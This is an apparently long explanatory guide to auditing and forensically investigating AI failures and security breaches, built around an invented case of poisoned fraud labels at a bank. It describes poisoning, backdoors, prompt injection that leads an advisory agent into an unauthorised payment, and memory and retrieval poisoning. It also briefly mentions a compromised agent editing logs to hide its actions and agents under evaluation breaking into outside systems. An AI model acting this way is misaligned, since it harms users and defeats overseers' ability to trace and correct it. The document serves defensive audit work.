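| European white paper, as Riksrevisjonen applied it | Together, under "robustness and security" | Controls, documents and measured results | In questions on privacy and equal treatment |
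| NIST framework | Separate entries in one framework | Measured results, plus incident response | A task for governance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | One management system; detailed security controls usually come from ISO/IEC 27001 | Causes of departures from the standard's requirements | Part of the requirements the organisation must identify |
| Benbouzid and colleagues | Together, for whichever lifecycle steps are in scope | Gaps between specification and implementation | One standard among several |
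| Brundage and colleagues | Separate risk categories under one lead auditor | Claims, controls and practices | One source of criteria, with company policy and industry practice |

### What the comparison leaves open

The biggest gap in these frameworks is guidance on finding the cause of a failure. Most of them suit an auditor who arrives before anything has gone wrong. Raji's failure analysis works forward from an imagined fault to its effects, but the bank's auditor has to work back from missed frauds to their cause. Raji and colleagues do ask for a history file from which a later investigator could reconstruct the important decisions. Brundage and colleagues want a serious incident to trigger a review, but the review they describe tests whether controls were in place and whether people made appropriate decisions about risk. Neither framework gives a procedure for determining whether the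 frauds were missed because customers changed or because someone stole a login. ISO/IEC 42001 does oblige an organisation to determine the causes of a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), but leaves the method to the organisation.

Every row includes security, though sometimes only in part. Brundage and colleagues define the information security category as failures of confidentiality or integrity. If a flood of junk requests left the bank's payments without scores for an hour, that would be neither, so an auditor using this scheme should add availability. Riksrevisjonen covers availability with one question about regular monitoring and another about backups.

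The Norwegian list has a different weakness in its scoring. Auditors rate each answer low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and report the percentage achieved under each principle. "Robustness and security" has sixteen questions, on subjects as different as passwords, backups, training data and whether the system has met its objectives. Suppose all sixteen apply to a system, and it scores low on both questions about user access and high on the other fourteen. Its score is 87.5 per cent. A system with excellent access control and two serious weaknesses in its training and test data could get the same score. Riksrevisjonen sensibly calls the result an activity level, partly because not every requirement matters equally for every system. But an auditor who has to tell a failure from a breach should report the individual answers instead of the percentage.

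Legal compliance is usually one of several sources of audit criteria, so it is easy to overlook. The UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* warns that developers who concentrate on numerical performance measures can neglect compliance, transparency and fairness. Auditors can make the same mistake, because those measures are already available to check. The rules also cover some risks better than others. Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of leading AI companies, state laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All of them fully cover information security, but only the EU code fully covers unintended behaviour. Where the EU code doesn't apply, an auditor may therefore have only vague standards for assessing a model's mistakes, despite having firm ones for model theft.

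The frameworks also work at different levels, and a finding at one level can mislead readers about another. SAI Israel (2026) coordinated an audit across the countries of 12 European audit offices, which examined how well governments had prepared for AI, including legally and ethically. Such an audit can find a country well prepared without establishing that any particular system works. Brundage and colleagues worry about the opposite error, where readers take a careful audit of one model as a verdict on the whole company. The company may run other versions with fewer safeguards, change a filter the week after the audit, or protect its stored models badly even if it protects its public service well. The scope of the bank's audit should therefore name the version of the model, the dates, the retraining script, the label table and the customer reporting form. If it names only "the June model",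 the auditor could test that model thoroughly without opening the table where the tampering took place.

### What the pilot audits could and could not examine

Benbouzid and colleagues tried their method on two systems. One, provided by an industrial supplier, recommends settings for a complex safety component that must work on slopes and across a range of temperatures. Engineers see a ranked list of settings, choose one and apply it by hand. The auditors found that the screen did not clearly show how uncertain the recommendations were. Nobody recorded which settings the engineers chose, so nobody could tell whether they were using their judgement or just taking the top suggestion. The auditors proposed logging the choices and running trials with a shuffled list to see whether engineers still picked the first option. They also asked for documented thresholds of acceptable performance.

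Some of the data and models from the system's development were no longer accessible, and in their summary the auditors listed the evaluation measures, model specification, training and validation as "not known". They left out data management because it belonged to older infrastructure that had already received substantial scrutiny. They marked the security assessment "not relevant" and described the context as not safety-critical.

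These last entries are hard to reconcile with a system that calibrates a safety component. The system bases its recommendations on stored expert knowledge, so someone who altered that knowledge could presumably skew them. The earlier scrutiny may well have covered this risk, but the auditors don't describe checking the stored knowledge for tampering. A reader who saw only the auditors' recommendations on logging and uncertainty might assume that someone had checked it.

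The other pilot concerned GARMI, a research robot that helps elderly people with tasks such as rehabilitation exercises. It stops an exercise if its software detects pain in the patient's face on camera. The project had not yet produced data and models to audit, so the pilot offers no evidence on how often the robot would miss a patient's pain. The auditors listed what the team should document and asked it to show compliance with EU data protection law, because the cameras record faces and bodies. The team planned to examine security as the project went on.

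Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should check whether a system is auditable before planning the audit, and should start early, because root causes become harder to trace later. They also use colour to mark the lifecycle steps they covered, as a rough measure of coverage. These practices are useful, but neither pilot investigated an actual failure or breach. The method may help an auditor do so, but the pilots didn't test this.

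The Norwegian audit went further and examined real systems, but it too left out part of security. Riksrevisjonen asked about passwords, logs and manipulated datasets, but did not assess whether the agencies had built security in from the start. It reasoned that general security management covers this, and that none of the four systems faced attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning. For one system, used in medical diagnosis, it added that relevant security measures were closely linked to performance monitoring, which it examined elsewhere. The judgement may have been right for these four systems, but it would be risky at the bank, because performance monitoring detects tampering only if the tampering changes the measured performance.

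### One joint audit or separate audits

The main argument for separate audits is that testing a fraud model and testing a bank's defences take different skills, and few people are good at both. Brundage and colleagues point out that security already has an established supply of specialist testers. Security auditors may also need to see details that the bank would rather not show a data scientist. Some laws already split the work. California's privacy law, for example, requires a cybersecurity audit separately from an assessment of risks to consumers.

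Separate audits work badly when each auditor relies on something that only the other can check, because both can do competent work and still miss an attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 frauds took place in June and the ring relabelled 250 of them as legitimate. The model caught 600 of the other 750 and none of the relabelled ones. A performance auditor who trusts the label table would calculate that the model caught 600 of 750 frauds, or 80 per cent, the same as in the spring. It actually caught 600 of 1,000, or 60 per cent. The security auditor may find the shared password, but needs someone who understands fraud to say which of the month's label changes were false.

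A single defect can also matter to both auditors. Beckstrom discusses overfitting, in which a model learns its training data too closely and then does worse on new data. *Information security and integrity*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), treats overfitting as a weakness that privacy attacks can exploit, because the model retains particular examples. A performance auditor might accept some overfitting if the model still met its targets, without knowing that the overfitting made customers' records easier to extract.

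Combining security and performance in one audit doesn't guarantee that anyone makes these connections. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists both among the aims of an AI audit, but a team of data scientists could work through such a list and spend little time on security. Joint audits also cost more to coordinate, and a small organisation may have to buy the two parts at different times.

An investigation like the bank's would probably work best as one audit with separate performance and security examiners, separate findings and a lead who is responsible for the whole scope. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement. They say that even if a company contracts its security assessment separately, the lead auditor must see the findings and make sure that no gap remains between conventional risks, such as theft, and AI-specific ones, such as poisoning. At the bank, the lead should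 assign an examiner from each side to the label table, the retraining script and the customer reporting form. The performance examiner should not rely on the labels until the security examiner has checked who changed them. The security examiner should not dismiss a change as routine until a fraud analyst has looked at a sample.

If the bank can afford only separate audits, the two auditors should at least exchange their scopes before they start and their findings before they report. An auditor who leaves something out because another team covers it should ask for that team's report and check that it covers the same system and dates. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the final report list every exclusion with its reason, including any refusal of access. They say auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

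## Keeping the records that will show the cause

Neither examiner can check a record that nobody kept. Suppose the bank's engineer retrains the fraud model from the live label table and saves no copy. In July the auditor finds a fraudulent payment that the table marks as legitimate. The fraud ring may have relabelled it, an analyst may have made a mistake, or the customer may never have reported the fraud. The row looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know what the label was before, who changed it, and when.

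In 2018, Papernot called for research into "reliable records of compromise". He pointed out that poisoning and some other attacks aim to change a model's behaviour without the defender knowing, so holding anyone accountable depends on tracing that behaviour back to the data.

### The records each explanation needs

| Possible explanation | Records that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Customers changed how they pay | Monthly statistics on payments, by type; every version of the model, with its scores on a fixed set of test payments |
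| The retraining script had a bug | Every version of the script; an identifier for each training run that links script, data and model |
| Someone tampered with the labels | Logins to the label table; every edit, with the old value, the account and the time; hashes of the table |
| Someone copied customer data | Logs of reads and exports, and of who queried the model and how often |
| The service went down | Request counts, response times and outages |
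| The model met its target but protected one group less well | Fraud losses by customer group; dated versions of the specification and the names of those who approved them |

Versions, input statistics and test results help an auditor decide whether a model performed badly and why. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, lists a log of the model's predictions, tracking of training experiments, and unique identifiers for datasets and training runs. If the bank had also kept the datasets, the auditor could rebuild the June model and compare the June labels with May's. The auditor would still need an access log to find out who edited the labels.

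The bank can use hashes to check that log. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing even one label almost certainly changes it. If the bank hashes the label table every night and the hash changes on a day with no logged edits, either the log failed or someone changed the table by another route. The fraud ring would leave no such mismatch if it used the clerks' password, because the log would record its edits. Those entries would still establish a breach, since clerks may not edit the labels, but the shared password would hide who made them. To find out, the bank would at least need a record of the device and network address behind each login.

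An intruder may also edit the log. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of programs that run language models on a user's own computer, recommends that each log entry include a hash of the previous entry. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. Someone with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain, so the bank should regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the team.

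Records of how a model treats different groups are often missing, even where developers have shown an interest in responsible machine learning. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 GitHub projects that all showed some concern for principles such as fairness or privacy. Only 118 of 5,733 calls to software libraries built for such purposes concerned fairness, and the developers generally did not log fairness measures. A regulated bank may keep better records than public code projects, but the auditor should check before planning to rely on them.

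### White-, grey- and black-box access

Even if a record exists, the investigator may be unable to get it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can access.

| Access | What the investigator can collect | Typical investigator | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), training data and settings, as well as the grey-box records | The model's owner | A detailed causal account that others can reproduce |
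| Grey-box | Logs, prompts, retrieved documents, records of an agent's actions, and configuration | A company that uses another company's model | A partial reconstruction and a probable cause |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs, timing, and whatever version the provider reports | A regulator or outside response team | A description of the behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

In one invented example, a financial advisory firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm has grey-box access and can't examine the model itself. It finds a suspect entry among the documents the assistant retrieves, but that entry does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. It also finds that the checks on transactions ran as configured. The model's provider can examine the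 model, and links the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data (extra training data that adapt a model to a task). A regulator with black-box access can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but not whether the cause lay in the model or in the documents the assistant retrieved.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the provider's finding as high confidence, the firm's as medium and the regulator's as low. These ratings only illustrate the scheme, which they offer as a starting point and which has not been tested on a body of real investigations. They also warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce, which is a reason for caution about the provider's "high" rating.

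White-box access may also fail to settle whether there was a breach. The provider might show that certain examples caused the steering but still need its access logs to find out whether they came from an attacker or from a careless contractor with permission to edit the data. Access is often incomplete, too. An investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or logs but not the instructions that the operator gave the model. The bank trained its own fraud model, so it should have white-box access, but if nobody saved June's labels, the auditor lacks the most important evidence.

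### Collecting what disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers often follow an *order of volatility*, collecting first whatever will vanish soonest. They copy a machine's memory before its disk, for example. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for AI systems, from the most volatile evidence to the least:

1. **Accelerator memory**, the working memory of the chips that run the model. New work may overwrite it within a single request, and recovery usually requires tools that someone installed beforehand.
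2. **The assembled context window**, meaning everything the model received for one request, including the operator's instructions, the user's prompt and any retrieved documents. It usually disappears with the request unless the operator logged it.
3. **Network traffic in transit**, including an agent's calls to outside tools. Someone has to be capturing it at the time.
4. **The host computer's memory.** Investigators can copy it with conventional methods, but current tools struggle to interpret the AI software's data.
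5. **Logs of requests and responses**, which are usually easy to collect if the operator turned logging on.
6. **The retrieval store**, the collection of documents the system can look up. People add and remove documents, so a copy shows only one moment.
7. **Agents' saved memory and records of their actions**, where the software keeps them.
8. **Weights and checkpoints** (saved copies of the model), which are stable but available only to whoever holds them.
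9. **Training data and the history of how developers built the model.** This evidence is the most stable and often the most informative about poisoning, but it usually stays with the developer.

The rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would be more informative. But the party an incident first affects often has the least access to the evidence that best explains it. The advisory firm notices the harm and may have logs of it, but the provider holds the weights and training data that could explain it. The firm can do little about that after the event, but beforehand it can decide to log each context window and negotiate a right to the provider's records.

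The order needs adapting for the bank because people are constantly editing its live label table, and the order puts training data last on the assumption that they change slowly. The auditor should copy the table on arrival, along with the June model and the access logs, before the next monthly retraining.

### When the provider has changed the model

A regulator who replays the advisory firm's prompts in September may be testing a different model from the one that advised clients in June. Providers can update or retire a model without telling its users, and an unchanged version name doesn't prove that the system behind it stayed the same.

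Chance complicates the test too, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the June model gave the fraudulent advice in 2 per cent of relevant conversations (an invented figure). If nothing had changed, a regulator who replayed 100 independent conversations would still have a roughly 13 per cent chance (0.98<sup>100</sup>) of seeing no fraudulent advice. With 500 replays, that chance would be close to zero. But a regulator who saw none still couldn't tell whether the provider had removed a poisoned model, made an unrelated update, or left the model alone while the firm deleted a document that had triggered the advice.

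Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieval store and serving conditions that produced it. For example, a provider might attach to every response a signed hash of the weights and settings in use. The regulator could then compare June's hash with September's and learn that the model had changed, but could test the original only if the provider had kept it. Until such attestation exists, an outside investigator should ask the provider for disclosure early and save every transcript with its time and reported version.

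### Extra records for agents

An agent's mistake can begin many steps before the harm, so a final input and output may reveal little about the cause. Drawing on 23 experts, Pustozerova and colleagues list what a security report on an agent should cover. Their list includes:

- what the agent read from and wrote to its memory and other data, with the source or version of outside material;
- which tools it could use and which it did use, with the arguments it passed and the responses it received;
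- the delegation chain, meaning the person or agent that started the task and everyone who passed it on;
- the identity and authentication tokens behind its actions;
- its reasoning text and its messages to other agents.

When the advisory assistant made an unauthorised transaction, the payment tool may have malfunctioned, or the assistant may have passed it the wrong amount. The assistant may also have followed an instruction that someone hid in a document, which is prompt injection, while the tool worked correctly. A log that records only "payment sent" doesn't show which of these happened. The auditor also needs to know whose permissions the assistant used. The access controls may have worked as designed if the permissions were the client's own, but if they were someone else's, the auditor has to find out how the assistant got them.

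Technical logs can also miss what happened between people and the agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions do not capture breakdowns in delegation and human oversight. If an employee approved the transaction, for example, the log may record the click but not what the employee saw beforehand or whether they had the authority to refuse.

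More detailed logs also create risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide what it did, so operators should store them where the agent can't edit them. The logs may also contain customers' secrets and working credentials. An operator could reduce that risk by recording an identifier for each authentication token instead of the token itself. How far back such logs should go is still unsettled.

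### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will require the systems it classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The text published by the Council of the European Union specifies what the records must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

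Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of their financial-services records. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator may be able to read how a system was meant to work long after the logs of its actual behaviour are gone.

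None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. The bank's model may never be covered, because Annex III includes credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection.

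Six months may also be too short. Suppose someone plants a false note in the advisory assistant's memory on 10 January, the assistant begins to act on it in June, and the firm notices on 1 August. If the firm deletes logs after six months, its records start on 1 February. The auditor can still read the note but can't see who wrote it, so can't tell tampering from an authorised employee's mistake.

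Good defences can make this problem worse. Papernot suggested testing each retrained model on held-out data and discarding it if its performance had changed too much. This makes an attack harder by forcing the attacker to introduce changes gradually, but it also makes it more likely that the logs of the attack's first steps will be gone before the attack ends.

Six months is a minimum, so operators can often keep logs longer if data protection law allows it. Full prompts are bulky and may contain personal data. Edit histories, hashes and version records are usually much smaller, and a firm could keep them for years after deleting the prompts. It would lose some evidence of what the model read, but could still find out which account changed the model's memory.

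A written retention policy isn't enough. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says mid-sized companies usually have one but often can't prove that it covers the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An auditor can check this before anything goes wrong by picking a decision from five months ago and asking staff to produce its input, the model version and the relevant access records.

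## Sorting an event whose cause is still unknown

Suppose the bank kept good records. Its monitoring report on 1 July shows that the fraud model caught only 60 per cent of fraudulent payments in June, down from 80 per cent in the spring. Nobody knows why, and the engineer plans to retrain the model in two days. The auditor has to act before the cause is known, and some of the obvious actions would destroy the evidence needed to find it.

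### The first hours

1. Copy whatever will change soonest, before anyone retrains the model or resets a password. Hash each copy and note who made it and when.
2. List every cause that could produce the symptom, including harm without an attack.
3. Ask which observation would come out differently under each cause, and start with the cheap ones.
4. Assign a provisional class.
5. Write down what would change that class, and set a date for looking at it again.

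The second step guards against assuming an attacker. In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) say an investigation must establish whether the failure was malicious, what sequence of events led to it, who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun go a little further. Their null hypothesis, which stands unless evidence overturns it, is "benign but harmful" behaviour, in which a model that is working faithfully produces a harmful output without being attacked.

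For the third step, the bank's auditor could run the May and June models on the same sample of June payments, with labels that staff have confirmed by phoning customers. If both models miss the same instant transfers, the payments have probably changed, unless any tampering began before May. If only the June model misses them, something went wrong in the June retraining. The cause could be false labels or a bug in the script, and the table's edit history would help the auditor tell which.

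An auditor can provisionally class an event as both a failure and a possible breach. The June model falls short of its specification whatever the cause, so the auditor can record a performance failure immediately and mark the breach as "not ruled out". Some events are plainly both failures and breaches, such as the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under evaluation got into outside systems. If the logs that would reveal a breach are missing, the entry should be "undetermined", because the auditor can't tell without them whether a breach occurred.

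The conditions for revision should be specific. The bank's auditor might write that any label edit by an account without editing rights establishes a breach, and that the security team will be called in the same day. Writing this down before opening the logs makes it harder to explain away an awkward entry later.

### Causes that look alike from outside

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of possible causes is a good starting point for the second step. The last column below gives examples of what an auditor might look for at the bank or at the advisory firm whose assistant promoted a fraudulent product.

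| Possible cause | What happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone tampered with the training data | Performance recovers after retraining on labels restored from before the suspect edits |
| Backdoor | Someone built in a behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off | The failures share an odd feature, while ordinary test scores stay normal |
| Prompt injection | The model followed instructions hidden in material it read | The behaviour stops when the auditor removes that material and replays the request |
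| Retrieval poisoning | Someone planted false documents in the store the system consults | The store's history shows an unexplained addition just before the trouble |
| Jailbreak | A user talked the model out of its safety rules | The user's own messages contain the attempt |
| Drift | The data or the model's behaviour changed over time | An older model also does badly on new payments but still does well on old ones |
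| Substituted model | Someone replaced or altered the model before or after delivery | The running model's hash differs from the approved one |
| Benign but harmful | The system worked as built and still did harm | The records are complete, and the tests for the other causes find nothing |

A client of the advisory firm sees the same bad recommendation whether the model is faulty, a retrieved document is faulty or someone has swapped the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call separating such causes the central difficulty for an investigator who has only inputs and outputs. At the bank, poisoning and drift are the two causes most likely to be confused, since either can lower the catch rate gradually.

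The list is incomplete. Baggili and Behzadan add faults that involve no attacker, such as a badly chosen training objective, unrepresentative data, and random bit flips in memory caused by cosmic rays. The bank's script bug would be another.

Some of the tests can also mislead. Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, imagine an attacker who buys a delivery drone, changes its objective so that it drops a parcel on a person, and then restores the original settings. An investigator who then seized the drone and compared its software with the manufacturer's copy would find that they matched. A matching hash therefore shows only that the model was in its original state when someone computed the hash.

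Schneider and Breitinger suggest comparing a suspect model with normal ones, for example by checking whether it reacts unusually strongly to objects connected with the incident. But two models can differ even if nobody tampered with either, because training starts from random values, shuffles the data and runs on hardware that doesn't always add numbers in the same order. The auditor would therefore need several normal models to know how much difference to expect. Schneider and Breitinger's case study is fictitious, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how well it works in real investigations.

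### How far an alarm moves the odds

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that attacks cause 1 per cent of unexplained drops in performance, and that the bank's alarm goes off for 90 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of benign events. Out of 10,000 unexplained drops, 100 are attacks and 9,900 are benign. The alarm goes off for 90 of the attacks and 495 of the benign events. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore 90 in 585, or about 15 per cent.

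Most alarms are false because benign events are so much more common than attacks, even though the alarm detects nine attacks in ten. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only 10 of the 9,415 drops without one are attacks, or about one in 940.

Now the auditor finds an unauthorised write to the label table, and suppose such a write is 50 times likelier when there has been an attack than when there has not. It is easiest to work with odds, the chance of an attack divided by the chance of no attack. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how much likelier it is under attack:

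odds = (1 / 99) × (0.90 / 0.05) × 50 ≈ 9.1

Odds of 9.1 to 1 are a probability of about 90 per cent.

This multiplication assumes that the alarm and the write are independent once we know whether there was an attack. Benign events with an unauthorised write must set off the alarm no more often than other benign events, and the same must hold among attacks. This assumption could easily be false. For example, an engineer whose editing rights had lapsed might correct thousands of labels at once, which would be an unauthorised write and might also change the data enough to set off the alarm. If, among events that set off the alarm, an unauthorised write is only 10 times as likely in an attack as in a benign event, the probability of an attack is about 65 per cent.

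The 90 per cent is the probability that an attack caused the drop. The auditor can record a breach of integrity as soon as they have verified the log entry, even if the cause of the drop is still unknown.

The probability that an attack caused the drop also depends heavily on the assumption that attacks cause 1 per cent of drops. With the same two pieces of evidence, it is about 47 per cent if attacks cause one drop in a thousand and about 98 per cent if they cause one in twenty.

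### What is known about real base rates

The available surveys don't contain that number because they count practitioners, not drops in performance. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3 per cent) said yes, but only five described an attack specific to machine learning. Nine gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches, and four described ordinary attacks, such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

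Even the five are doubtful. Two involved autonomous vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this intentionally. Another respondent said that workers who felt threatened by automation would "either stall or sabotage" the labelling of training data, which may or may not involve tampering. Another described something like a poisoning attack, in which one over-represented family of malware had made a retrained model worse, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

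*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer et al., 2024) combines earlier reports with newly collected ones, for a total of only 32 AI security incidents. Many stemmed from a failure to follow ordinary good security and privacy practices.

The numbers may be small because outsiders often can't reach the data. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners, of whom only 6.6 per cent said that third parties could access their training data. But about 41 per cent drew at least 5 per cent of that data from public sources, where somebody could tamper with it before collection, and nearly half fine-tuned models made by others. Respondents could also report only the routes they knew about. The bank's own table may look closed to outsiders, but its labels come from customers' fraud reports.

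Pustozerova and colleagues, citing earlier studies, say that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks optimised against a model. The fraud ring could still poison the bank's labels, but it might need only a clerk's password to do so. This suggests checking the logins before looking for subtle statistical traces in the data.

Public incident counts are larger but measure something different. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reports that the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection, had indexed more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020, 279 of them since the start of 2025, covering harms and near misses of every kind. Piao and colleagues examined 320 earlier entries involving AI vendors and found that most public incidents concerned content safety, such as harmful output. Pustozerova and colleagues plot 2026 incidents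 from a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. A large share involve language models and agents, and a significant share of those are security-related. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a study that documented 89 real-world attack scenarios.

An auditor can't divide one of these counts by another to get a base rate, because reporting distorts both. Some attacks never reach a database, perhaps because the victim doesn't notice them or fears that a report would expose its intellectual property. Some ordinary failures go unrecorded too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that 87 per cent of reported security incidents in financial-sector data were breaches in one period and 96 per cent in another. In such statistics a breach usually means a confirmed disclosure of data, which is narrower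 than the meaning used here. The percentages are probably this high because firms handle lesser incidents internally and only call in outside investigators, who supply the data, after a breach. A bank that used 96 per cent as its base rate would attribute almost every month of poor performance to an intruder.

The bank's own history may be a better guide, though a weak one. Suppose it has resolved 40 earlier drops and found no attack behind any of them. The true rate of attacks among such drops could still plausibly be as high as 7 per cent, and at that rate the alarm alone would make an attack more likely than not. This also assumes that the earlier investigations would have found any attack. The auditor should therefore do the calculation with a low and a high base rate, and report both answers.

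### How companies sort incoming reports

Software companies face a similar problem when an outsider reports a bug. Many use a bug bar, a reference table that helps engineers decide how to treat each kind of report. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a machine learning supplement to Microsoft's bug bar. It has nine rows, from data poisoning to membership inference, each with a description and usually an example. A separate Microsoft classification for AI systems sets severity levels.

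The supplement deliberately covers only malicious behaviour. Its table has no row for drift or for a bug in the script, so an engineer with an unexplained drop in accuracy can use it to list possible attacks but not to decide whether there was one.

Some of its examples show the limits of relying on one's own logs. In one, a company trains a model on futures prices from a well-known website, and an attacker breaks into the website and alters the prices. The company's access logs would show only its usual download. In another, trolls use certain words until a moderation model learns to ban those words, which locks out legitimate users whose names match. The lockout looks like a fault in the model, but it is a loss of availability caused by an attack.

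Large AI developers increasingly separate security bugs from other unwanted behaviour. In March 2026, OpenAI added a reward programme for safety reports alongside its existing security programme (OpenAI, 2026). The safety programme accepts reports of some risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, such as agents taking harmful actions. Flaws that let users reach data or functions beyond their permissions belong in the security programme. Staff from both programmes sort the reports and can transfer them between the two. Jailbreaks are out of scope, including those that only produce rude language or easily searchable information, although OpenAI runs private campaigns on some types of harm.

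Other developers make similar distinctions. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected up to August 2025, Google directs abuse risks to a dedicated channel, and Anthropic invites reports on model safety. Some policies use the effect on a victim as the test. For example, one accepts certain reports only if the model's output changes the state of a victim's account or data.

Companies use these rules to decide which reports to pay for and who should fix the problem, so an auditor should borrow them with care. OpenAI's safety programme accepts a report that hostile text can hijack a user's agent only if the hijacking works at least half the time. In an invented example, an attack that works 10 per cent of the time and reaches 1,000 agents would fall short of this threshold but still hijack about 100 of them. The rerouting is worth copying, because a report can still reach the right team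 if the first person to read it misclassifies it.

### Who takes over when a crime is suspected

Under US law, the National Transportation Safety Board normally leads the investigation of an air accident. The Board must give investigative priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, determines that circumstances reasonably indicate that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The Board may still continue its own investigation.

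The handover requires only a reasonable indication that a crime *may* have been the cause, which is far less than proof. This low threshold makes sense because criminal investigators need to protect evidence before anyone can be sure there was a crime. Because the safety investigation can continue, the public may still learn about a mechanical weakness even if the suspicion of a crime proves wrong.

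The bank could adopt a similar rule, under which an unauthorised write would put the security team in charge of the evidence while the data scientists used copies to keep testing whether customers had changed. Wreckage stays more or less as it fell, but the bank's model keeps scoring payments and its label table keeps changing. The bank therefore has to decide in advance who can order the handover and stop the retraining, which may have to happen at a weekend.

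Aviation also offers lessons in getting people to speak up. Pustozerova and colleagues point to an EU regulation that requires people to report aviation occurrences, treats reporters non-punitively, and removes identifying details. An engineer who overwrote the labels by mistake could save the bank days of investigation by saying so on the first morning, but has less reason to do so if the first person to ask is looking for someone to blame.

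### The cost of a wrong first guess

If the bank mistakes an attack for drift, the fraud ring keeps its login, and the logs of the first intrusion may expire before anyone looks for them. If it mistakes drift for an attack, it may needlessly lock analysts out of the label table and alarm customers or a regulator. Meanwhile, the model keeps missing fraud in instant transfers because the people who could fix it are waiting for the security team.

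Missing an attack will often cost more than raising a false alarm, but that doesn't justify calling every event an attack. The auditor can decide on each action separately, based on what a wrong guess would cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that copying the evidence costs $1,000 and that losing it would cost $200,000 if there had been an attack. Copying is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 0.5 per cent. The 1 per cent base rate is higher than that, so the auditor should make the copies before checking any alarm.

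Postponing the retraining is a closer call. Say a week's delay costs $30,000 in extra fraud if the customers have changed, while retraining on poisoned labels costs $200,000 if there has been an attack. Postponing is the cheaper choice if the chance of an attack, *p*, satisfies

200,000 × *p* > 30,000 × (1 − *p*)

which means *p* above about 13 per cent. The alarm's 15 per cent is just enough. The bank would be right to postpone even though an attack remained unlikely, and right to retrain as soon as an analyst had checked the labels.

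Accusing a clerk requires much stronger evidence. Even when an attack is 90 per cent likely, one such event in ten has another cause. The chance that this particular clerk attacked the bank is lower than 90 per cent, because several clerks share the password.

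## Tracing a performance failure to its causal factors

With the evidence copied and the retraining postponed, the bank's auditor can test explanations for the fall from 80 to 60 per cent. For each one, the auditor has to name a condition, say what would have happened without it, and give the evidence. "The model was wrong" doesn't explain the fall, because it is true of every missed fraud. It would be true whether customers changed, the script dropped a week of reports or the ring edited the labels, so it doesn't tell the bank what to repair.

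### What counts as a cause

The usual test is counterfactual, comparing what happened with what would have happened if only one condition had been different. To test the suspect labels, the auditor can undo the edits, retrain with the same script and settings, and score both models on the same payments. If the model trained on the restored labels catches more fraud, the edits were a causal factor. Because results vary by chance between training runs, the auditor should train each version several times and compare the averages.

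A condition can be a causal factor without being enough to cause the failure by itself. Suppose the model would have caught 80 per cent of fraud by value in an ordinary June. The new instant transfers alone would have cut that to 77, the false labels alone would have cut it to 76, and together they cut it to 73 (invented figures). The specification requires 75, so the model would have met its target if either condition had been absent. Both are therefore contributing causes.

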